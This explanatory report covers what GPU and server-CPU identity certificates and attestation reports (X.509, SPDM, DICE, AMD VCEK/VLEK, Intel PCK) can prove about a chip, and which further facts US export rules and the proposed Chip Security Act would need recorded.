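# What identity certificates in GPUs and server CPUs attest, and what chip governance would still need to know

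## Device certificates, signed reports and outside records

A device certificate is a signed statement, rooted in the chipmaker, that ties a cryptographic key to one chip and a few facts about it. Nvidia issues such certificates for its data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most of the work in training and running AI models, and AMD and Intel issue them for server processors. A chip that holds the matching key can prove over a network who made it, which model it is and how recent its firmware is. (Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls it.)

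Chip governance, meaning the rules on who may buy and use the most powerful AI chips, depends on facts that the makers' certificates don't contain. An export official wants to know who owns a chip, who uses it, where it is and what it is computing. Some of this information could come from other sources, and how much trust it deserves depends on where it is recorded and who recorded it.

### Keys and signatures

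Chips prove their identity with public key cryptography. Each chip has a pair of matching large numbers: a private key, which should never leave the chip, and a public key, which anyone may have. The chip uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Without the private key, nobody can in practice make a signature that passes.

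Suppose a company called Tarn makes an AI accelerator, the T9, and gives each one a key pair during or after manufacture. DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, an industry standard for how the parts of a computer identify themselves to each other, lets the manufacturer choose how to make keys but strongly recommends a unique key for each device. If Tarn gave a whole batch the same key, a signature would show only that some T9 from the batch had answered.

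Even when a private key is unique, a valid signature shows only that the signer holds it, not that it is stored in a T9 rather than a laptop. Tarn therefore issues a certificate to vouch that the key is in a T9.

### What an X.509 certificate contains

The usual format for certificates is X.509, which dates from 1988 and since 1996 has had room for extra fields. Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, sets out how the internet uses it. The T9's certificate might look like this:

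| Field | In the T9's certificate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Tarn T9 Family Key | Whose key signed the certificate |
| Subject | Tarn Semiconductor, Leeds, GB; T9 Device Key | The name that goes with the public key |
| Validity dates | 3 March 2026, no fixed end | How long the issuer undertakes to keep track of the certificate's status |
| Serial number | 58213 | The issuer's number for this certificate |
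| Public key | A long number | What a verifier needs to check the T9's signatures |
| Custom extensions | Model T9; chip identifier 7F3A09C2; security version 4 | Facts that Tarn chose to add |

Some of these entries are easy to misread. The serial number identifies the certificate, not the chip. Cooper requires only that an issuer never use the same number twice, so if Tarn reissued the certificate for the same T9, the serial number would change. A page on the wiki of the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, decodes a real AMD certificate whose serial number is 0; the number that identifies the processor is in a custom extension. A registry that filed chips under certificate serial numbers would therefore misidentify them. Similarly, Leeds is Tarn's address, not the chip's location. The AMD certificate lists Santa Clara, California in the same field, wherever the processor may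 be.

The open-ended validity is normal for hardware. Cooper gives the example of a certificate that binds a device's model and serial number to its key for the device's whole life. For such certificates, Cooper recommends an end date in the last second of the year 9999.

Any organisation can define custom certificate extensions, so the format allows a field for an owner or an export licence. However, existing verification software would not recognise a new field. It must reject the whole certificate if the issuer marks the extension as critical, and may skip the extension if it is non-critical. Verifiers would therefore need a software update to read the field.

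### The certificate chain

Tarn signs the T9's certificate with the T9 Family Key, so a verifier needs a reason to trust that key. Tarn supplies a second certificate, for the family key, and signs it with its root key. The root key has its own certificate, signed with the root key itself. These three certificates form the certificate chain. AMD's real chain has the same three levels, with a middle certificate for each product family.

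A verifier checks each signature in the chain with the public key from the level above, and matches the issuer's name in each certificate to the subject's name in the certificate above it. Because there is no level above the root, the verifier must already have Tarn's root key from a source it trusts. The rest of the chain can come over untrusted channels, since any tampering would invalidate a signature. AMD and NVIDIA each run a public web service for their certificates. NVIDIA's is called NVIDIA Device Identity Services.

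If a thief extracts the T9's private key, Tarn can revoke the certificate by adding its serial number to a signed list. Issuers publish these lists at regular intervals, and Cooper gives hourly, daily and weekly as examples. Until the next list appears, even a careful verifier will still accept the stolen key.

### A challenge, step by step

Anyone can copy a certificate, so possession of one proves nothing. The verifier has to make the T9 use its private key.

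1. The verifier asks for the T9's certificate chain and checks it, along with the validity dates and the revocation list.
2. The verifier picks a random number, which engineers call a nonce, and sends it to the T9. It must be unpredictable; DMTF suggests at least 64 random bits.
3. A protected part of the T9 collects the chip's current state. It reads settings from the hardware and takes a fingerprint of the loaded firmware.
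4. The T9 puts the nonce and the state into one message and signs it with the private key. The result is an attestation report.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key from the certificate, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The verifier compares the reported state with a list of acceptable values, which would normally come from Tarn.

A replayed answer from last month fails at step 5 because it has the wrong nonce. A counterfeit chip fails because Tarn never certified its key. The exchange does not stop a relay, in which a machine with no T9 forwards the challenge to a genuine T9 elsewhere and returns its answer.

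*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the chip in this exchange the attester. It also distinguishes the verifier, which judges the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the verdict. One organisation can be both, but chip governance might well use two, with a technical body checking the signatures and a licensing office deciding how to act on the result.

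SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is the protocol for asking a device for its certificates and measurements. A measurement is a record of firmware or settings, usually a fingerprint. DMTF announced in March 2026 that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted SPDM. The adopted text is version 1.3.1, although DMTF had already published 1.4.0, and documentation from NVIDIA (2025) for its network devices still refers to 1.1. A device's features are worth checking as well as its version, because DMTF's rules require only the opening messages about versions, capabilities and algorithms, and some error handling. Support for certificates, challenges and measurements is optional. The identity challenge and the request for measurements are separate messages, and signing the measurements is optional. "Supports SPDM" on a data sheet therefore doesn't establish that a chip can produce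 the signed report in step 4.

### Version numbers, firmware hashes and DICE

The T9's firmware can appear in a certificate or a report in two forms. One is a security version number, a counter that Tarn raises when it releases a security fix. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* cautions that this number might not correspond to the functional version, so a release with new features and no security fixes could keep the old number. Because the numbers are ordered, a verifier can require 4 or higher and leave that rule unchanged until Tarn releases another security fix.

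A firmware hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that the chip computes from the firmware. It identifies one exact build, but hashes have no order. A verifier that receives an unfamiliar hash cannot tell a new release from an old one, or from malware, unless somebody maintains a list of known builds. Hashes and version numbers often appear together. Source code from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, reproduces a standard certificate extension with optional fields for vendor, model, version, security version number and firmware hashes.

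DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is a method of deriving a chip's keys from a built-in secret and the firmware the chip loads. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives the simplest version as

CDI = H( UDS || H(FMC) )

Here H is a hash function, UDS is the unique secret inside the chip, FMC is the first code to run after the engine, and || means joining two values end to end. The result is the compound device identifier (CDI), from which keys are derived. If malware replaces the FMC, the inner hash and the CDI both change, so the malware never gets the old CDI. A legitimate update to the FMC also changes the CDI. According to Android's *Device Identifier Composition Engine*, the process then repeats, with the CDI replacing the secret for the next stage of start-up, and each stage signs a certificate for the one after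 it. The engine does not measure itself, so if a manufacturer can update it, the CDI will not normally show the update, and users have to trust the update process.

A T9 with DICE would therefore produce some certificates of its own. DMTF treats the chain from the root down to the device certificate as fixed, meaning the device cannot alter it by itself, while certificates below that point may change whenever the device restarts. As evidence, those lower certificates are closer to reports, because they contain what the chip measured at start-up and nothing that Tarn checked at the factory.

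### Three places where a fact can live

Any fact about the T9 can live in its certificate, in its attestation report or in a record outside the chip.

The certificate suits facts that never change, such as the maker, the model and the chip identifier, because the issuer fixes its contents at signing. It is a poor place to record ownership, which can change. If Tarn wrote the first buyer's name into the certificate and the buyer sold the chip a year later, the signature would still be valid, but the name would be wrong. Tarn could revoke the certificate and issue another, but only if somebody told it about the sale. Cooper foresaw a version of this problem and says that as other tools for managing attributes appear, it may be better to limit how many go into a certificate.

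An attestation report is only as current as the last challenge, and it can cover only what the chip can detect: its settings, its firmware, and whether anyone has switched on a debugging mode. A T9 cannot detect a sale or the grant of a licence. Somebody could store an owner's name in its memory and have the chip sign it, but the signature would show only that the text was in memory.

A standard format may have a field for a fact that a device cannot report. The Entity Attestation Token is a standard format for signed claims about a device. A simple token holds a nonce, a permanent device identifier, a manufacturer number, and the name and version of the device's software. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* also defines a location claim with latitude and longitude. A chip with no source of position cannot fill it in, and a device that has one may report a position from hours earlier. The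 format also allows a second kind of identifier that can change when a device changes hands. A verifier could learn from the change that something had happened to the device, but not who the new owner was.

An outside registry, meaning a database that attaches facts to a chip identifier, can hold the buyer, the licence number, the data centre's address or anything else someone enters. Lundblade and colleagues already expect that a verifier may look up a device's identifier in a database and add what it finds to the result. They give the manufacturer's name as an example, but the same lookup could return the chip's owner.

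The database is only as reliable as whoever maintains it. The T9's signature covers only the identifier, so if a clerk enters the wrong buyer, or a buyer resells the chip without telling anyone, every cryptographic check will still pass. If the verifier merges facts from the chip and the database into a single signed result, the reader may also be unable to tell them apart. Lundblade and colleagues leave it to each relying party to learn how its verifier works. That seems too loose for an export record, and marking every entry with its origin and date would be safer.

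### Why makers built device certificates

Device certificates exist so that people can trust a machine they cannot see. A hospital that rents a T9 in someone else's data centre wants evidence that the chip is genuine and the firmware patched before sending patient records there. It may also want protection from the data centre's own staff.

Birkholz and colleagues describe seven uses for remote attestation. One is releasing confidential data only to machines in a known good state. In another, the owner of a machine learning model withholds the model, or the key that decrypts it, until a device passes attestation, partly to keep the device's buyer from seeing the model's details. The use closest to tracing hardware is a network operator's inventory of the machines on its own network.

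The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has a draft specification whose contributors include engineers from AMD, Nvidia and Google. The specification describes how data-centre operators can add their own certificates to devices, so that one root key works for a fleet from many vendors and a break-in at one vendor does less damage. Tenants who lease the devices can also add certificates.

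In all these arrangements the parties already know each other. The hospital has a contract with the data centre and pays it every month, so it doesn't need the T9 to identify the operator. In the token standard, Lundblade and colleagues likewise specify that the "entity" in an Entity Attestation Token is never a person or an organisation. For example, the entity can be the hardware and software behind a website, but not the company that runs it.

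## The facts about a chip that export rules depend on

Unlike a hospital that rents a T9, an export official often doesn't know which company runs the data centre, and may not know which country the chip is in. The most important rules here are American, because US companies design most of the leading AI chips and US export law continues to apply to those chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers the main rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations.

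### What an export licence names

Suppose Tarn wants to ship 1,000 T9s to Malaysia. A leasing company in Singapore is buying them, a freight firm will handle them on the way, and a data-centre company in Johor will install them and rent them out. Tarn's licence application would name:

- the item, by export classification, model, quantity and value
- the purchaser, which is the leasing company
- any intermediate consignee, such as the freight firm
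- the ultimate consignee, meaning the main party abroad that receives the goods, here the Johor company
- the end user, meaning whoever receives and ultimately uses the goods
- the end use
- the destination country

The export classification is a code, such as 3A090 for the most powerful AI chips or 4A090 for computers that contain them. The code depends largely on performance, so a verifier that reads the model from a certificate can look up the classification.

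The licence covers 1,000 T9s but doesn't identify the individual chips. If the Johor company later shows an inspector 1,000 genuine T9s, the inspector can't tell from the licence whether they are the ones Tarn shipped.

The end user is harder to identify. The Johor company takes delivery of the machines and switches them on, so Tarn could reasonably name it as both ultimate consignee and end user. But the company's tenants, who never take delivery of the machines, will be the ones computing on the T9s.

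A licence can also matter long after delivery. Export law calls a shipment from one foreign country to another a "reexport", and a change of end user or end use within a country an "in-country transfer". A T9 can therefore be transferred without leaving its rack, and a location check would not detect the transfer.

Some licences depend on facts about a company's whole business. In January 2026 the Federal Register published conditions for licences to ship certain AI chips to China and Macau. One condition caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of what customers in the United States have received for use there. Only the maker's sales records can show whether shipments are within that cap. Another condition requires the ultimate consignee to screen its customers so that prohibited parties don't get remote access.

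Exporters may also soon have to investigate who owns their customers. The US government keeps lists of companies that it restricts from buying controlled goods, and in September 2025 it extended some of these restrictions to the listed companies' affiliates. It later suspended the change, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, a registry will need to record both who holds title to a chip and who owns the company buying or using it.

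### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations. The Bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows the exception. According to the Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to bring remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipments.

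Under the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to certain users. Those users are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The data centre can be anywhere. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking.

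Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It would take about 760 H100s to reach the threshold.

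The total can cover several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes "linked data centres" as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.6 million and the operator needs a licence, even though the chips and their certificates are the same.

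Three other features of the rule affect what a record would have to contain.

First, the duty to get a licence continues after the sale. If the Johor company starts with Malaysian tenants and later rents enough T9s to a Chinese one, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or another party, must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. A record that stops at delivery would not show the later rental.

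The customer's name may also not be enough, because a tenant with a Singapore address may have a parent in Beijing or may resell the computing power. The rule covers indirect access, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership. The operator can see who pays its invoices, but has to rely on documents and other companies' answers to learn who owns the tenant and who uses the computing power.

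The licence requirement also depends on end use, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. If two Chinese tenants rented the same number of T9s in the same building, one to recommend shoes and the other to train a language model, only the second rental would trigger the licence requirement.

The same rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Tarn's shipment to Johor therefore needs a licence regardless of who the tenants are, unless the buyer's side qualifies for that exemption.

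On 1 December 2026, CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that a Malaysian minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers. Device certificates alone would not solve that problem, because a verifier has to reach a chip before it can send a challenge, and Malaysia was asking who had the chips. Cotton (2025), a US senator, had suggested in a letter to the Commerce Secretary helping Malaysia to screen the ultimate owners of its new data-centre companies.

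Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as issues to raise. A record built now would be more useful if it stored the number and model of chips each customer uses, rather than a yes-or-no entry for "above the threshold", because those details will still be usable if the threshold changes.

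### The Chip Security Act

Neither a licence nor the remote-access rule requires a technical check on each chip after delivery. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, could add that requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version on 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later.

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would cover advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require any such product to have "chip security mechanisms", which verify location, before it is exported, reexported or transferred in-country. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a product was somewhere other than the location given in the application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with.

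The Chip Security Act's definition of "chip security mechanism" covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which expressly includes periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end user's approved site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, counts about four options and reads the bill as letting Commerce choose among them.

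Another option is to verify a chip's location by timing signals. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the response. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Engineers dispute how well this would work. A signed declaration from the operator of where its chips are would be cheaper than an audit or a timing network, but it would depend on the operator's honesty.

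The Act could therefore take effect without any change to the chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up text from July, had already changed the requirement that products be "outfitted with" mechanisms to say "secured by", which an audit could more easily satisfy.

The two main versions differ in several other ways:

| Provision | Senate text, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 |
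|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What they must check | The product's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A mechanism's failure to confirm that no such diversion has happened, including cases with evidence of tampering |
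| Deadline for the reporting duty | 180 days | A final rule within one year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years |
| Requiring those mechanisms | Commerce must do so within two years of the study, if it finds any appropriate | Commerce may do so within two years of the study |
| Government record of location and end user | Optional | Optional |

The March version calls for less precise information. A timing check showing only that a T9 was within 1,000 kilometres of Johor would rule out China, without identifying the building or even the country it was in.

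The March text's reporting rule is stricter than the Senate text's in one respect. If a T9 stopped answering challenges, the March text could require Tarn to report it once Tarn had had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The Senate text would not require a report until Tarn received credible information that something was wrong. But the March reporting clause concerns diversion to a destination, so it would not cover a T9 that stayed in Johor while its tenant changed, although the remote-access rule might.

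Rehman objects to the slower timetable, under which further mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. Rehman also argues that audits should be random or announced at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because an operator that knows the date can move incriminating equipment off site.

Certificates could also help auditors catch an operator who shows them the same 1,000 T9s at two sites in different weeks. Counting machines would not reveal this, but auditors who challenge each chip and record its identifier would find the duplicates when they compared lists.

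Beyond location, the U.S. Senate text tells Commerce to study ways of checking what a chip is computing ("workload verification") and ways of changing how an illicitly acquired chip functions. The study would have to cover each method's effect on performance, its risk of introducing new vulnerabilities and the expected cost of defeating it at scale.

The Senate text also lets Commerce verify a product's ownership and location, keep a record of each product's location and current end user, and require licence holders to supply the information. The record is the closest thing in the bill to a registry, but a covered product can be a whole computer, so one entry might stand for a server with eight GPUs. If someone replaced those GPUs with weaker ones and sold the originals, the entry would look the same unless it also listed the chip identifiers.

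The bill is not yet law. The House committee's vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Act's best chance of passing is now as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to that bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In mid-November, Rehman described the Chip Security Act as part of the negotiations.

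On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a slate of chip bills for the defence package, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott had given the last approval three export-control bills needed, and that Congress might release the package within days. The package's final wording could differ from the March text.

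For another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the chip's model matters most. The bill would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The older H200 can currently be sold there case by case.

### Nine facts to record

The table lists the facts that these rules and bills depend on. "CSA" stands for the Chip Security Act, "owner" means whoever holds title to the chip, and "operator" means whoever runs the machine.

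| Fact | Who can know it | How often it changes | Which rule or bill needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | The maker, and anyone who can challenge the chip | Never, in normal use | None directly; a record under the CSA would need it to tell products apart |
| Model | The maker, and anyone who can challenge the chip | Never | Licences; the remote-access rule's TPP count; the AI Overwatch Act |
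| Firmware state | The operator, and a verifier with a fresh attestation report | With each update | None directly; useful for tampering reports under the CSA |
| Owner | The seller, the buyer and sometimes a lender | At each sale | The remote-access rule, for who must get a licence; ownership checks under the CSA |
| Operator | The owner and the direct customers | When the chip or the contract to run it changes hands | The remote-access rule |
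| End user | The operator, often only as far as its direct customer | Within hours, where customers rent briefly | Licences; the remote-access rule, along with the user's headquarters and ultimate parent; the CSA's record |
| End use | The end user, and partly the operator | With each computing job | Licences; the remote-access rule's exemption for recommender systems |
| Location | The operator, and an inspector on site | Rarely, but a move can take a day | Licences, including those for the five named countries; the CSA |
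| Links to other chips | The operator and its network engineers | When somebody rewires or reconfigures the network | The remote-access rule's total across linked sites |

How quickly these facts change matters as much as the facts themselves. A yearly audit might be adequate for ownership, but it would provide almost no information about who used a rented T9 between visits. A record of end users needs either frequent reports from the operator or a duty to report when a customer crosses a threshold.

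International agreements on AI would need similar facts about chips. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way for countries to check each other's compliance with rules on training large AI models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, developers would keep enough information to show inspectors how they had trained it, and governments would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. Governments would need to know each chip's identity, owner and location to find it, and would need detailed evidence of its end use to check compliance.

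Rehman argues that the Chip Security Act's record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. But the record would cover only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, and other signatories would also want to know about chips inside the country.

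## Reading the certificates of AMD and Intel server processors

An AI server contains one or more server processors (CPUs) as well as GPUs. The CPUs start the machine, run its operating system and pass work to the GPUs. AMD and Intel certify their CPUs mainly to support confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Of the nine facts that export rules depend on, these certificates supply the chip's identity, an approximate model and a minimum firmware version. One AMD certificate contains a cloud provider's name but not the chip identifier.

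### AMD's chip certificate, the VCEK

Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, which are software computers that share a physical server. AMD's SEV-SNP technology encrypts the memory of each virtual machine, and a small security processor inside the CPU signs attestation reports about it. The key for those signatures is normally the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) sets out the format of its certificate. The useful facts are in custom extensions:

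- productName: the product line and the revision of the silicon, such as "Milan-B0"
- blSPL, teeSPL, snpSPL and ucodeSPL: security version numbers for the bootloader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode, which is low-level code for the CPU's cores
- fmcSPL: a fifth security version number, on Turin processors only
- hwID: the chip identifier
- structVersion: 0 or 1, depending on which set of version numbers the certificate uses

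A few version fields, such as spl_4, are unused and always contain zero. Software that interpreted the zero as a sign of an unpatched component would raise a false alarm.

Milan, Genoa, Siena and Turin are AMD's code names for product lines within its EPYC range of server processors. Each line includes many models, with different speeds and numbers of cores. If a buyer pays for the fastest Milan and receives the slowest, and both are revision B0, the productName field will not reveal the substitution. The exact model therefore has to be recorded from another source, such as the packing list. The issuer's name is even less precise, because Siena processors share Genoa's root and intermediate keys and so have the same issuer.

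### Serial number, address and dates

AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number 0, so an ordinary revocation list can't revoke just one of them. If a thief extracted the key of one Genoa processor, a revocation entry for number 0 would match the certificate of every Genoa. To block only the stolen key, a verifier would have to keep its own list of hwIDs.

Intel, like AMD, has its headquarters in Santa Clara and puts that address in the subject field. The location in the certificate is therefore the same for every AMD and Intel server, regardless of where the server is.

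The certificate's dates don't show when AMD sold the chip. AMD makes each certificate when somebody requests it and doesn't store a copy. The start date is one day before the date of issue, to prevent errors when the customer's clock and AMD's differ. The end date is seven years after issue. A certificate requested for a Milan chip on 5 December 2026 will be valid from 4 December 2026 to 5 December 2033, even if AMD sold the chip in 2021.

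A second request a week later would produce a certificate with different dates and a different signature, so a registry that identified chips by a fingerprint of the whole certificate file would count the same Milan processor twice.

### Which firmware the chip is running

A VCEK is unique to one chip running one combination of firmware versions. When the operator installs a security update that raises a version number, the chip gets a new key and needs a new certificate, but its hwID stays the same. A registry should therefore identify chips by hwID rather than by public key, or it will lose track of them when operators install these updates.

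Anyone requesting a certificate sends AMD's web service the product line, the hwID and version numbers of their own choosing. AMD accepts values from 0 to 255 for microcode and from 0 to 127 for each of the other three components, so a single Milan processor could have 128 × 128 × 128 × 256 certificates, or about 537 million.

AMD's specification allows customers to request those certificates for firmware versions that don't exist yet, so that they can install an update without waiting for a new certificate. The same document also lists an error for any version number above the latest, so the service may reject such requests in practice. Even then, somebody could get a certificate with the latest version numbers for a chip that has never been updated.

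Only a signature shows which firmware versions the chip can run. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), a chip can compute the keys for its current versions and older ones, but not newer ones. If a certificate lists version 20 of the SEV-SNP firmware and the matching key has signed a fresh report, the chip has version 20 or later.

The installed firmware version may well be later than the one the certificate lists, because the operator can tell the chip to keep using an older key while customers fetch new certificates. If an operator installs version 21 but leaves the reported version at 20, the chip signs with the key for version 20, and the certificate also lists 20. The attestation report has separate fields for the reported and current versions, so a verifier can find version 21 there.

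A third field in the report gives the committed version. An operator can try new firmware and go back to the old version if something breaks, but once the operator commits the new version, the firmware no longer accepts older ones. A record that has to remain true after the day of the check should therefore use the committed version, since the operator could still reverse an uncommitted update.

AMD can certify versions that a chip has never run, so it must be able to compute the chip's future public keys without the chip. This implies that AMD keeps the secrets from which the keys derive, since the alternative would be to store hundreds of millions of public keys per chip. A verifier therefore relies on AMD to guard those secrets as well as to issue certificates correctly.

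### The hwID and the chance of a duplicate

The hwID is 64 bytes long (128 hexadecimal characters) on Milan, Genoa and Siena processors and 8 bytes (16 characters) on Turin, so a registry needs a field that accepts both lengths. Software that compares certificates with attestation reports also needs to account for the difference, because the report reserves 64 bytes for the identifier on every product, including Turin.

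AMD defines the newer identifier, which it calls a public serial number, as an 8-byte random number. Random numbers can repeat, so it is worth checking how likely that is. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Among 10 million chips there are about 50 trillion pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching. The chance of at least one duplicate is therefore about

(10⁷)² / (2 × 2⁶⁴) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁶

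or 3 in a million. For a billion chips it would be nearly 3%, but AMD could avoid even that by checking each new number against the ones it has already used. In a registry of realistic size, two entries with the same hwID almost certainly mean a clerical error, a resale or a fraud.

A random identifier contains no information about when AMD made the chip or which batch it came from. It also has no check digit, so mistyping one character produces another identifier that looks just as plausible. AMD's web service can catch such mistakes because it returns an error for identifiers that don't exist. But anyone with a copy of an identifier can look it up, so a successful lookup shows only that AMD made a chip with that identifier.

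### The VLEK, which names a cloud provider

AMD also offers a key that belongs to a cloud provider rather than to a chip, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). All of a provider's processors of the same product line and firmware version can sign with the same VLEK. The firmware specification explains how a processor gets it:

1. The provider connects to AMD's key service and sends the identifier of one processor and its firmware version.
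2. AMD computes the key material from a secret that it keeps for that provider, and encrypts it so that only that processor can decrypt it.
3. The provider loads the encrypted material into the processor.
4. The processor can then sign attestation reports with the VLEK instead of its own VCEK.

AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes the certificate for Milan and Genoa. Most of it matches the VCEK certificate, including the zero serial number and the Santa Clara address, but a csp_id field, which identifies the cloud provider, replaces the hwID.

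AMD copies the csp_id from the subject field of the provider's TLS certificate, the kind websites and other online services use to prove their identity. The csp_id might therefore be a subsidiary's name or a domain name, whereas the November 2026 remote-access rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The csp_id also gives no information about the provider's tenants or the server's location.

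The csp_id comes closest of the nine facts to identifying the operator, but it could go out of date after a sale. When someone loads the key material, AMD's firmware checks that it is meant for this processor and for the reported firmware version, but the specification includes no check on who is loading it or when. If a provider sold a server with a saved copy of the material, the buyer might be able to keep signing reports in the provider's name for as long as the reported version stayed the same.

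The requests AMD receives could be more useful to a registry than the certificate. Each request links a named provider to the identifier of one processor, so if AMD keeps the requests, it already has a partial list of which provider was running which chip, and when.

### Whether a VLEK report can still identify the chip

A VLEK certificate contains a provider's name but no chip identifier. The signed report has its own field for the identifier. According to AMD's firmware specification, the processor fills in this field unless the operator has switched on a setting called MASK_CHIP_ID, in which case the field contains zeros. This rule applies whichever key signs the report. A report signed with the VLEK can therefore contain the chip identifier, and together with its certificate it links one processor to one provider.

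The operator decides whether to mask the identifier, and a provider that adopted the VLEK to avoid using a chip-specific key may well mask it too. A regulator could require operators to leave it visible. Masking does little with a VCEK, because a verifier needs the VCEK certificate to check the signature, and that certificate contains the hwID.

Tenants may have another way to make the link. Unless the provider has disabled the VCEK for a virtual machine, its tenant can choose which key signs each report. A tenant could request one report under each key, then use the VCEK certificate to identify the chip and the VLEK certificate to identify the provider. Both reports would contain the same report ID, a number that the firmware assigns to each virtual machine for its lifetime. The tenant should make the two requests close together, because the virtual machine can move to another server with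 the same report ID.

Verification software may not preserve the link between a report and a specific chip. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft standard for describing AMD reports, treats the csp_id as the name of a group of machines and requires software to file VLEK-signed reports under that group. An auditor who wants to trace chips should check that the software also stores the chip identifier from the report.

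An auditor would also need to run a virtual machine on each server, because a request from inside the virtual machine can include the auditor's own nonce. In October 2024 AMD added a way for the operator to request a report on a running virtual machine, but the firmware fills the nonce field in these reports with zeros, so an operator could replay an old report.

A 32-byte field also holds data that the operator supplies when the virtual machine starts. The operator could put a fingerprint of an export licence there, but the processor's signature would not prove that the licence is genuine.

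### Intel's PCK certificate

Intel's equivalent is the certificate for the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel designed it for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects parts of a program in isolated areas of memory called enclaves. The certificate still matters on newer servers because Intel supports the same kind of attestation on all its products with TDX, which protects whole virtual machines.

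Intel (2020) gives the format in version 1.4 of its certificate specification. Every PCK certificate contains:

- PPID (platform provisioning ID), 16 bytes: the main identifier
- FMSPC, 6 bytes: the processor's family, model and stepping, the type of platform and, where it applies, a code for a customised version
- sixteen component versions: a security version number for each part of the hardware and low-level software
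- CPUSVN, 16 bytes: the processor's own security version value
- PCESVN: the security version of the Provisioning Certification Enclave, the Intel software that uses the PCK to vouch for other keys
- PCE-ID, 2 bytes: which version of that enclave generated the PPID and the PCK
- SGX type: the kind of memory protection

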